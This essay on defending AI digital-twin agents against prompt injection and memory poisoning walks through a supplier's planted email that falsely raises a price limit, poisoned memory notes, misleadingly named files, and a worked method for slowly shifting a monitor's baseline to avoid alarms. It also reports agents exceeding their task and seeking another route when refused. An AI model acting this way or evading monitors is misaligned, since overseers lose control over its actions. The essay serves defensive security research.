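Kale and Vishwanath define an injection as text that asks an agent to do something other than what its user requested. A detector that applied this definition perfectly would let through the supplier's email thanking the manager for agreeing to price differences of up to 6%, because the email doesn't ask for anything. It would also let through Supplier B's note about her priorities and a forged quality certificate, for the same reason.

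The other methods would probably miss these texts as well. A model that reads the false email can still repeat DataSentinel's key. TaskTracker checks for a change of task, but the twin is still processing an invoice, as the manager wanted. In MELON's second run, the model only summarises the email, so nothing prompts it to approve a payment. The approval therefore appears only in the normal run and raises no alarm.

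Comparing visible text with extracted text catches a false claim only if it is hidden, and would also flag hidden claims that are true. Training a classifier to flag any statement that could affect a purchase would not help, because it would have to flag every price quote.

The twin can't tell from the words "you agreed to 6%" whether the manager actually agreed. It has to ask her or check a record that the supplier could not have written.

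## Detecting a manipulated twin from its behaviour

The supplier's false email about 6% contains nothing a text detector would flag, but it makes the procurement twin start approving invoices that it used to send to the manager. Behavioural detection looks for such changes in what a twin does. It doesn't need to recognise the attack, so it could also work against new methods.

A monitor can track the twin's topics, wording, active hours and decisions, and compare what it says across channels. If the twin tells a supplier by email that the permitted price difference is 6% and tells a colleague in chat that it is 2%, at least one answer is wrong. Many differences between channels are harmless, though, because people write more loosely in chat and a well-designed twin should tell a supplier less than it tells a colleague.

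### TrendAI's five rules

Gelfand and colleagues propose five rules that a company could apply with records it already keeps. The harmless causes in the last column are inferred from how offices work.

| Rule | What triggers it | Data it joins | Harmless causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liveness | A query to the twin within five minutes of the owner's badge opening a door at another location | The twin's log and door-entry records | A colleague questions the twin while the owner visits another site |
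| Zombie twin | Any activity after the owner has left the company | The twin's log and leaving dates from human resources | A wrong leaving date, or a twin the company kept for a handover |
| Bulk export | An unusually large export within 24 hours, such as ten times the average | Exports from the twin's platform and their normal volume | A backup, a change of vendor or a legal request |
| After hours | Queries outside the owner's normal working pattern | The twin's log and the owner's usual hours, frequency and topics | A colleague in another time zone, or a deadline |
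| Authority | An approval above the owner's normal level | The twin's approval requests and past approvals | A promotion, a seasonal order or an annual contract |

Gelfand and colleagues report no test of any of these rules, so their detection rates and false positive rates are unknown.

The zombie rule should produce the fewest false alarms, because it only compares a date with a log. The authority rule is the most useful against injection, because the company holds the approval until a person checks it. But it would miss the supplier's inflated invoice for $8,660, which is under the manager's $10,000 limit and close to what she normally approves. The company would catch that invoice only if it had thought to monitor price differences as well as totals.

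Robert McArdle of TrendAI compared this monitoring to detecting dishonest employees. He gave IT Brew the example of someone who normally works nine to five and suddenly logs in at night to request hundreds of files. The comparison suits a hijacker who takes over a twin to copy its documents better than it suits prompt injection, because the planted text can arrive during working hours as ordinary mail, and the twin then acts from its usual server with its usual token.

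The tested method most similar to these rules is *TraceAegis* (2025), which looks for anomalies in the sequence of tools that an agent calls. It flags steps in an unexpected order and steps whose content doesn't fit together, and was tested in two agent scenarios. Checking the order of steps wouldn't expose the 6% fraud, because the twin takes the same steps for an honest invoice.

### Activity while the owner is away

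Gelfand and colleagues base the liveness rule on the idea that a twin can't be in two places at once, and they give this kind of signal their highest priority. This reasoning works for a person, but not for software meant to answer when its owner can't. For example, a rule that treated the owner's absence as suspicious would have flagged Bloor Research's maternity-leave twin every day.

Activity that only the owner should be able to perform is therefore a much better warning sign than activity in the owner's absence, which is not a warning by itself. Suppose someone logs in to the procurement twin's settings page as the manager, from an office in one city, two minutes after her badge opened a door in another. Either someone else has her login or her badge, or it is a false alarm because she is connecting through a company network that makes her appear to be elsewhere.

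To apply the rule this way, the log has to show whether each action came from the owner using her twin, an outsider asking it a question, or the twin starting work on its own. The baseline for working hours also has to come from the twin's own activity rather than the manager's office hours, because the twin may normally answer a team in Singapore overnight.

### How closely a twin matches its owner

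A company could also ask what the owner would have decided and investigate whenever the twin decides differently. This works only if a twin that hasn't been manipulated nearly always agrees with its owner, and the available measurements suggest that it doesn't.

The largest set comes from Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They ran 19 studies with 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions about themselves. They put each person's answers into a prompt for GPT-4.1 to make a twin, then gave the person and the twin the same new questions on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing news articles.

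They scored the twins on 164 outcomes by accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers, with 1 for a perfect relationship and 0 for none.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
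| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

On a seven-point scale, an accuracy of 0.748 means the twins' answers were off by about 1.5 points on average. Their answers were closer to the generic model's than to those of the people they copied. Switching to other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't help much, and the best correlation under any settings was 0.232.

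People are also inconsistent with themselves. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which twins were 72% accurate, which was 88% of the accuracy people achieved when they answered the same questions again. This implies that people matched their own earlier answers only about 82% of the time. All these figures come from surveys, and a twin with years of a manager's invoices might predict her next approval much better than it would predict her opinion of hiring algorithms.

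Models also have trouble with a person's wording. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 4,553 personas from social media, Telegram messages and novels. Given four replies and asked to pick the person's own, the best model was right 76.2% of the time overall, but its accuracy was 90.2% for characters in novels and 53.9% for social media users. When models had to write the reply and another model judged the result, the best score was 48.5%. On 50 social media items, GPT-5 scored 60% and three human annotators averaged 64%, so the task is hard for people as well. The models were weakest at tone and at recalling facts from the person's history.

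Friends may not be reliable judges either. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues introduced the Personal Imitation Game in *Who are you?* (2026). A judge chats with two hidden players and has to say which one is a particular friend. When all the players were people, the judges were right in 17 of 30 rounds. The team then built a twin of one of the researchers on Gemini 1.5 Pro, using an archive of 434,085 messages, and recruited 20 of his friends. In 7 of 10 rounds, the judges chose the twin over a friend imitating him, and in 13 of 20 they chose him over the twin. With so few rounds, all three results are compatible with guessing.

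Some of the friends said the twin overused emojis or failed to push back as the author would have. A monitor that compared the twin's wording with the author's could have flagged it as manipulated even though nobody had tampered with it.

People who know a twin's owner well may be better at noticing when the twin doesn't sound like them. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulated one volunteer with a small model and ten years of messages. Seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years picked the real replies as most plausible more often than those of any simulation. Five strangers preferred the replies of one simulation. A company therefore can't count on suppliers who don't know the owner to notice that a twin has stopped sounding like them.

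### Comparing the twin with its earlier self

When a twin imitates its person poorly, its ordinary errors are hard to tell from the effects of manipulation. Suppose the manager reviews 200 invoices, and her twin would have disagreed with her on 20 without any manipulation. A false record then changes the twin's decision on four more. She finds 24 disagreements but can't tell which four the false record caused. If the company has kept the twin's decisions on the same invoices from before the manipulation, it can compare them with the new ones. The 20 original errors appear in both sets, so only the four changed decisions differ.

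The calculation assumes that an unchanged twin gives the same answer twice, which language models often don't. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) therefore starts with a null test, asking an unchanged model the same questions twice to measure how much its answers vary by chance. He then fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and looked for changes in how they answered unrelated questions. Two of his three question sets had 30 questions, each in six wordings.

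This method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the model being tested rather than the AI judge that scored it, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. The change affected only some kinds of question, so a single overall score would not have shown it.

One of the models can reason before it answers. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the share of harmful training examples grew, but with reasoning on, they stayed normal even when three-quarters of the examples were harmful. A twin's operator should therefore test it with reasoning on and off where the product allows. Kaplan changed the models through fine-tuning, so his results don't show how well test questions would reveal a poisoned document store or memory.

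*ContextEcho* (2026) uses 25 fixed questions to measure how far 23 models depart from an assistant's usual manner during long programming sessions. Every question follows the same neutral introduction, and the AI judge isn't told when in the session each answer came. Other tools need no prepared questions. The Agent Stability Index in *Agent Drift* (2026) compares an agent's answers to similar requests in different periods, along with how often it calls each tool and with what settings. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) scores a programming agent's behaviour for signs that it has forgotten the user's rules. These projects study drift in ordinary use rather than attacks.

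For the procurement twin, the company could invent 50 cases and run them every month. In one, the packaging supplier's invoice is 5% over its order, and the right response is to ask the manager. The test has to use the twin's current documents and memory, because that is where a false record would be. Pulipaka and colleagues found that a poisoned note rarely affects unrelated tasks, so the test also has to name the supplier. It should run on an isolated copy, or the twin might approve a fictional invoice and save the approval as a precedent.

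If an answer changes, the company can rerun the case with last month's documents and memory. If the old answer returns, a document or memory entry probably caused the change. If it doesn't, the vendor may have updated the model. The manager may also have changed her rules, in which case the expected answer should change too.

Behavioural monitoring faces two obstacles. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the frameworks that companies use to run agents don't yet keep behavioural baselines across sessions, and monitoring can't reveal a backdoor in a model's weights until its trigger appears. If the trigger is a phrase that only the attacker knows, fifty test invoices are unlikely to contain it.

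### When the baseline moves

A monitor has to allow for legitimate change, so many systems compare new behaviour with a recent average. An attacker can exploit this by changing the twin's behaviour gradually. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a study of security logs, notes that such baselines can lose sensitivity when unusual behaviour persists, because that behaviour becomes part of what counts as normal.

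Suppose the monitor averages the price differences on the packaging supplier's last 20 invoices and flags any invoice whose difference is more than one percentage point above that average. The supplier sets the difference on each new invoice exactly one point above the current average, and the twin approves every invoice. After about 56 invoices, or about eleven weeks at one per working day, the average has risen by five points without an alarm.

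If the monitor instead averages every invoice on record, starting from the same 20, the *n*th invoice raises the average by only 1/*n* of a point, so the same rise takes about 3,000 invoices, or twelve years. This agrees with an earlier result, cited in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), that the number of planted items an attacker needs grows exponentially with the shift when a detector keeps all its data.

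Gradual poisoning can fail for other reasons. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested it on detectors that monitor industrial signals. For one part of a test signal, neither of its two algorithms could find a series of small steps that led to a significant attack.

If the baseline never drops old behaviour, the monitor could flag the twin's normal work for years after the manager gets a promotion and a higher limit. A better reference is a set of answers that the manager has approved and that changes only when she logs in to change it. The monthly test should compare the twin's answers with that set as well as with last month's answers, because a slow enough attack would pass every month-to-month comparison.

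### Tracing a wrong approval

Once a monitor or a person finds a bad decision, someone has to work out what caused it. Gelfand and colleagues warn that an investigation is impossible without a log of queries. They recommend strict limits on who can read the log, since it contains much of what the owner and her colleagues discuss.

The log should save the exact text the model had in its context for each decision, along with the source records needed for a repair. Here is how such a log might look after the false email, with invented item numbers.

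| Item | Content | Written by | What the twin had read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email 204 | Thanks the manager for accepting differences of up to 6% | Supplier | – |
| Reply 310 | Says that the price is within the agreed limit | Twin | Email 204 |
| Note 31 | The manager accepts up to 6% from this supplier | Twin | Email 204 |
| Approval 88 | Approves $8,710 against an order for $8,250 | Twin | Reply 310 and note 31 |

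An auditor questions approval 88 because the invoice is 5.6% over the order. The supplier's email wasn't in the context when the twin approved the invoice, so a search of that context would find only the twin's own reply and note. The log connects both to email 204. The auditor asks the manager whether the phone call took place, and she says it didn't. The company can then look for other approvals that trace back to the same email.

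A record can be in the context without affecting the decision. To check whether the three suspect items did, the auditor can rerun the invoice several times without them. If the twin now asks the manager each time, the items probably caused the approval.

Without such a log, the company can still search the document store for the likely cause. In *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), Zhang, Xin and colleagues describe RAGOrigin, a method that starts from a question and the wrong answer a user has reported. It takes the stored texts in order of similarity to the question, a few at a time, and checks whether each group leads the model to the same wrong answer. It stops once enough groups have produced different answers. It then scores the examined texts by similarity to the question, relevance and influence on the answer, and separates those with high scores from the rest. The researchers report high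 accuracy across seven datasets and 15 attacks. They also found that the earlier method in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) failed when attackers disguised the link between the planted text and the answer.

RAGOrigin assumes that someone has noticed the error and that poisoning caused it. It also searches the current store, so if the supplier's email is no longer in the mailbox, only a log that saved its text can show what it said.

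### Reviewing new memories

Monitoring can't catch a false note until the twin uses it in a task, which may take months, whereas a review can catch it on the day the twin writes it. The software would hold back each new note until the manager had seen it beside its source text and the name of that text's author. She would know at once that she never agreed to 6% by phone.

She won't read dozens of notes a day with that much care, so the software should send her only those that are based on an outsider's text and change a limit, a payment detail or a rule about whom to trust. The software can use the log to check where a note came from, but it needs another model to decide whether the note changes a rule, and that model could misjudge a carefully worded note.

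## Limiting what a manipulated twin can do

Behavioural monitoring often detects a bad approval only after the money has been sent, and attackers who keep trying can get past text detectors. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. Some designers therefore accept that the model will sometimes obey an attacker and limit the damage with ordinary software.

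### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, makes an agent plan its work before it reads anything an outsider wrote. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. In the procurement twin, they would work like this:

1. A planning model reads only the manager's request and her rules. It writes a short program that reads the invoice, looks up the purchase order, approves the invoice if it is within her limits, and otherwise asks her.
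2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When the program needs the amount or the order number, the interpreter gives the invoice to a second model that has no tools. This model returns only the values.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and the people who may read it. The labels follow the value through the rest of the program.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the values and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

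A command in the invoice reaches only the second model, which can't call tools or change the program. Simon Willison proposed this split between two models in 2023, but on its own it lets an attacker change the data an action uses, even when the action itself is correct. For example, the second model could return the attacker's bank account number, and the program would send the payment there. CaMeL added the labels to stop this.

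The protection depends on the policies. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' example policies forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. Applied literally, it would stop the procurement twin from paying any invoice, since the supplier always states the amount. A workable policy would take the bank account from the accounting system and accept the supplier's amount only if it is within the permitted 2% of the purchase order. A dishonest supplier could still overcharge by up to 2%.

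Labels can also stop some false statements that contain no instruction. If the twin takes a 6% limit from the supplier's thank-you email, the label shows that the number came from the supplier, and a policy can require limits to come from the manager. But the label has to stay with the number when the twin saves it in a note or repeats it in a reply.

CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, checks the whole program before it runs. A developer could require that every path to an approval include the purchase-order lookup. If a path skips the lookup, the checker returns that path to the planning model, which tries to repair the program. CaMeL alone checks each action only when the program reaches it, so it can waste a lot of work on a plan that was bound to fail.

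CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data can't choose the agent's actions, with only a small loss in task completion. It completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026).

### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

FIDES, a Microsoft design, lets the agent plan as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. One can list everyone who may have written it (*W*) and the other everyone who may read it (*R*). When the agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result gets

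*W* = *W*ₓ ∪ *W*ᵧ and *R* = *R*ₓ ∩ *R*ᵧ

so anyone who could have influenced either piece could have influenced the result, and only people allowed to read both may read it. If the packaging supplier may read its own contract but not a rival's quotation, the twin can't send it a comparison of the two.

When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it and shows the planning model only a placeholder. The planner can pass the placeholder to another tool without reading the text, or have a separate model answer a limited question about the text, such as whether an email requests a meeting. An attacker may be able to force the wrong answer, but a yes or no cannot contain a new instruction.

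Costa and colleagues tested the design with GPT-4o on AgentDojo but left out the limited answers because few of AgentDojo's tasks needed them. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack and the number of injections that succeeded in a separate test with attacks.

| Design | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack | Successful injections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
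| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks, and 16 points more with the reasoning model o1. With GPT-4o, however, average completion fell from about 84% for an ordinary agent without checks to 50% for FIDES, a drop that a company now running an unprotected twin would notice.

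The zeros should also be read with caution. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels fitted the test. A company would have to decide for itself which fields an outsider can write to, and one wrong label could let an attack through. AgentDojo's checker counted three successful attacks against FIDES with label checks, but the researchers rejected them after inspection. Some of the cases they rejected across the designs were attacks that changed text but not the agent's actions. Excluding those is reasonable for an agent that moves money, but less so for a twin that mainly produces text.

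### Six patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build agents on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Which action on the list it picks, if the attacker writes the request |
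| Plan, then execute | The model lists its actions before it reads outside data | The content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual model | A model without tools reads outside text, and the planner handles the result without seeing it | The text of that result |
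| Code, then execute | The planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL | The values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the request from the context before the model writes its answer | The search that the request started |

The last pattern suits a twin that talks to outsiders. If a supplier asks when the company will pay an invoice, the model could turn the question into a database query. The software would then delete the supplier's message before the model wrote its reply, so any instruction in the message could not affect the wording.

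### When the next step is in the message

A twin can't plan everything in advance if it has to read a message to find out what to do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this a minor problem for an email assistant, because they think it very unlikely that the assistant would need outside text to determine its actions. That holds when an owner asks for a summary or a vacation notice, but it is less convincing for a twin that handles whatever colleagues ask while its owner is away.

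In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that AgentDojo hides the problem because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan midway. They wrote 60 tasks that all require such a change. Each includes at least one helpful instruction in outside text, such as a checkout page that requires a login. They combined these tasks with attacks to make 560 test cases. The table covers two of the models.

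| Design | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Attacks succeeded, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attacks succeeded, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

Progent restricts which tools the agent may use and updates the restrictions during a task. DRIFT starts with a plan, but a second check can approve departures from it. Both did better than CaMeL but still completed far fewer tasks than an undefended agent.

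CaMeL scored zero on tasks that were all of a kind it can't do, so the score doesn't predict how much of a twin's work would fail. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, whereas a real twin could ask when its plan ran out. The objection is still sound, because FIDES blocked several AgentDojo tasks in which the user asked the agent to follow instructions in a file, which is a normal thing to ask of an assistant.

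A planner can try to cover more possibilities in advance, but its programs become long. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for operating a computer averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

Costa and colleagues' limited answers offer a more practical compromise. The procurement twin could have a separate model sort each message into an invoice, a request for a contract, a meeting or anything else. The first three would each start a fixed plan, and the rest would go to the manager. A colleague's message could then trigger only jobs she had already allowed.

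### Pincer, a twin that grants permissions

*Pincer* (Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to control what another may open. The researchers call the controlling model a "digital twin" because it learns which files a user lets an agent read or change, then decides as that user would. It doesn't write or speak for the user. The agent it controls, called the worker, could be any assistant, including an AI twin that does write or speak for its user. The researchers built Pincer at the University of California, Berkeley, for programming agents.

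Such agents often ask for permission so many times that the user stops reading the requests, and permissions granted in a hurry tend to stay in force. Claude Code's automatic screening reduces the number of requests, but it can't easily predict what a script will do when it runs. Pincer restricts access to files rather than commands. The operating system blocks the worker from opening a contract, whether through a command or a script, unless the permission twin has granted access. That access ends when the task does.

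The permission twin would be useless if the attacker could talk to it freely, so Pincer gives it a trusted state containing the user's current and past prompts and the permissions the user has granted. This isn't enough to decide which files a task needs, because a prompt such as "Summarize my tax documents" doesn't include their location. Pincer therefore adds a record of the files that the worker opened for earlier prompts.

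That record contains file names, which an attacker may have chosen. Someone who can add files to a shared project could give one a name that makes it look like a misplaced tax return. Pincer replaces each part of a file's path with a random-looking code that depends on a secret key. For example, "contracts/packaging/2026" might become "k4/t9/b2", and another file in the same folder "k4/t9/m7". The permission twin can see that the two files share a folder and that the user's earlier tasks needed that folder, but it can't see the original names. A fixed code without a secret key would be weaker, because a model may have seen the codes for common words during training.

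The permission twin then votes three times on each request.

| Vote | What the model sees | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *v*₁ | The trusted state, the coded record of earlier access and the coded request | To decide without any readable text from an outsider |
| *v*₂ | All of that, plus the file's contents, the worker's reason and its earlier requests | To apply rules about content, such as a ban on files with passwords |
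| *v*₃ | The same as *v*₁, plus a coded access policy that the twin wrote when the task began | To notice when a task grows beyond the original request |

With 1 for a grant and 0 for a refusal, the decision is

*v*₁ ∧ *v*₂ ∧ *v*₃

which equals 1 only if all three votes do. A malicious file might win the second vote, since the model reads its contents, but it would still need the other two. The third vote is partly exposed as well, because the permission twin sees the real file names when it writes the policy. Rathee and colleagues accepted this because a policy based on real names cut the attack success rate from 40% to 20%.

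The paper proves that Pincer never grants a request that the first vote would refuse. The proof is short because a single refusal blocks access. An attacker therefore can't get a file merely by writing persuasive text in it or giving a persuasive reason to open it.

The theorem doesn't establish that the first vote is right, since that vote is a language model's judgement and a model can misread a user's habits. The codes also preserve location, so a malicious file that reaches a familiar folder benefits from that folder's history. If the user pastes an outsider's text into a prompt, that text counts as trusted under the theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover what the worker does with a file after opening it.

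### How Pincer performed

Rathee and colleagues used two Claude models to generate the files and work history of a fictional software developer and a fictional litigation lawyer. The developer had 33 files and 40 past prompts, and the developer's tests included 66 attacks and 81 legitimate tasks. The lawyer had 95 files and 60 past prompts, and the lawyer's tests included 72 attacks and 80 legitimate tasks. The worker and the permission twin both ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 in the developer's tests and on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 in the lawyer's.

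Some attacks put instructions in the worker's stated reason for a request. Others put instructions in files or planted a false authorisation in the judge's memory. The rest disguised a forbidden file by giving it an innocent name or making it seem to belong somewhere else.

The researchers compared Pincer with four simpler gates. The fixed judge is a model with general safety rules and no knowledge of the user. The learning judge knows the user's history, but its memory is unprotected. The last two use an access policy that a model writes at the start of each task. One applies the policy by matching file paths, and the other has a model apply it. The table covers only cases in which the worker asked for the file in question.

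| Gate | Developer: forbidden requests granted | Developer: legitimate requests granted | Lawyer: forbidden requests granted | Lawyer: legitimate requests granted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed judge | 48.9% | 98.1% | 30.9% | 93.7% |
| Learning judge | 61.9% | 98.1% | 32.6% | 96.2% |
| Policy with path matching | 63.5% | 91.3% | 16.0% | 98.1% |
| Policy with a model | 59.8% | 94.8% | 18.2% | 96.9% |
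| Pincer | 28.4% | 89.7% | 8.1% | 90.9% |

Pincer granted the fewest forbidden requests and the fewest legitimate ones. Its advantage was greatest against files that seemed to belong elsewhere, and it did much better than the learning judge against memory poisoning. That fits the design, since both gates learn from the user's history but only Pincer keeps readable outside text out of part of the decision.

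A gate that grants more than a quarter of forbidden requests is a weak last line of defence. The lawyer's result is better, but each persona used a different model, so either the files or the model could explain the difference. The personas are also synthetic, so it's unclear whether Pincer could learn a real person's less consistent habits. Rathee and colleagues don't report any attacks revised to beat the three votes.

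The other gates used about two to five times as many tokens as an agent without a gate, and Pincer used two to three times as many as those gates. About half of Pincer's tokens went to the permission twin rereading and reasoning about the whole history for every request. The researchers expect to reduce this by summarising the history and handling several requests together.

Pincer would fit only part of the procurement twin's work. It could learn that a packaging invoice needs the packaging folder and refuse access to a rival's contract. But the tests covered only files, and an approval in the accounting system isn't a file. Pincer also relies on a user's prompt to judge what a task needs. When a supplier's email starts the task, there is no prompt from the manager, so the permission twin would have only her standing instructions.

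### Narrow permissions and signed mandates

A company can also reduce the twin's permissions without adding a second model. Hardy's remedy for a confused deputy was a key that works for one file. The equivalent for a twin would be a token that lets it approve one numbered invoice, up to the amount of the purchase order, and expires an hour later. The twin could read the records of the supplier on that invoice but no others. A daily limit in the accounting system would cap the total amount it could approve.

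Restrictions of this kind can leave an agent almost as useful when its tasks are simple. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* cites results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, in which Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. The much lower completion rates on Li and colleagues' tasks suggest that permissions are harder to set when the work is less predictable.

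The limits also have to be more specific than a type of action. *Bounded Agents* (2026) identifies 14 AgentDojo cases in which the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user's legitimate task, so a rule about action types couldn't separate them. The procurement twin has the same problem with fraudulent invoices. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) saw agents do more than they were asked while staying within their permissions. When refused an action, such agents also look for another way to finish the task. For example, a twin that can't approve a payment could ask a colleague who can.

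A signed payment mandate moves the job of checking payments to the payment service. The manager approves a short record that names the payee, maximum amount, purpose and expiry date. Her device signs the record with a secret key, and the payment service refuses any payment that doesn't match the signed terms. A twin manipulated by planted text can't forge the signature as long as it has no access to the key.

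A mandate proves that the manager's device approved particular terms, not that she had good reasons to approve them. If a false email persuades her to accept a higher price, the signature will still be valid. A broad mandate, such as one for any packaging supplier up to $10,000, would also leave the twin nearly as much freedom as it has now.

### Asking the owner

Confirmation should stop many attacks if the owner reads each request carefully, but people often don't. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 users of AI agents. Only 3 read permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The sample is small, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found a similar problem in 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompts didn't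 give them enough information to decide.

Better permission prompts can help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most products show the user only a raw command on one line. In *Options, Not Clicks*, participants chose limited permissions 3.5 times as often with an interface that made such permissions easier to grant.

A manipulated twin that writes its own approval prompts can describe an inflated invoice as "within the agreed limit". *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) also cites work on "approval laundering", in which the user approves one action and the agent carries out another.

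The accounting system should therefore send the request to the manager's phone itself, through a channel that the twin can't write to. The request would show the payee, bank account, amount and purchase order from the system's own records, without the twin's explanation. Her approval would apply only to that payment. For the $8,660 invoice, she would see that the price was 5% above the $8,250 on the order.

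She will read these requests only if they are rare. The system could ask her about a new bank account, a price outside her limits or a supplier's first invoice, and let the twin handle the rest. An attacker could keep each false charge small enough to avoid a request, but the daily limit would cap how much they could take each day.

### What the twin can still tell people

Together, these controls would make it hard to steal a large sum directly through the procurement twin. The table shows how they apply to attacks described earlier.

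| Attack | Main control | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An invoice tells the twin to skip the purchase-order check | A fixed plan, and a check in the accounting system | The supplier overcharges within the permitted 2% |
| A false email raises the limit to 6% | Labels that require limits to come from the manager | A saved note or reply loses its label |
| An email asks for a rival's prices | Labels that list who may read each record | The twin's choices hint at what it has read |
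| An invoice gives a new bank account | Confirmation on the manager's phone | She approves without checking |
| A supplier's note changes the manager's priorities | Fixed weights on her settings page | Flattering text still affects the scores |
| The twin tells a colleague that she has cleared a payment | Limits on what the twin may claim | The colleague believes another false message |

The last row is the hardest to control. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against assuming that messages inside an organisation are safe to send without review, because an attacker could use one to get a coworker to approve something or ignore an alert. A fixed plan wouldn't prevent this if it already included a message to that coworker, since planted text could still change the message's content.

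FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, has the same gap. It lets some messages contain untrusted text as long as the recipient is trusted and is allowed to read it, and it treats answers to the user as having no consequences that need checking. The user of an ordinary assistant can judge its answer, but a colleague who asks the procurement twin whether the manager has cleared a payment may take the twin's answer as the manager's decision.

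Software could prevent the twin from composing its own answers to questions about approvals. The twin would instead return a link to the entry in the accounting system, which would show whether the approval exists. For other questions, the twin could cite its sources in each reply, so a colleague would see that a claim about prices came from the supplier and that the manager hadn't confirmed it.

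These measures don't cover advice. A twin that has absorbed a supplier's slanted account of a late delivery can repeat it to a colleague without claiming any approval or revealing anything secret. The company could tell employees never to pay, share a password or change a supplier's details on the twin's word alone. They would then have to check the record or wait for the manager, which would use up some of the time the twin was meant to save.
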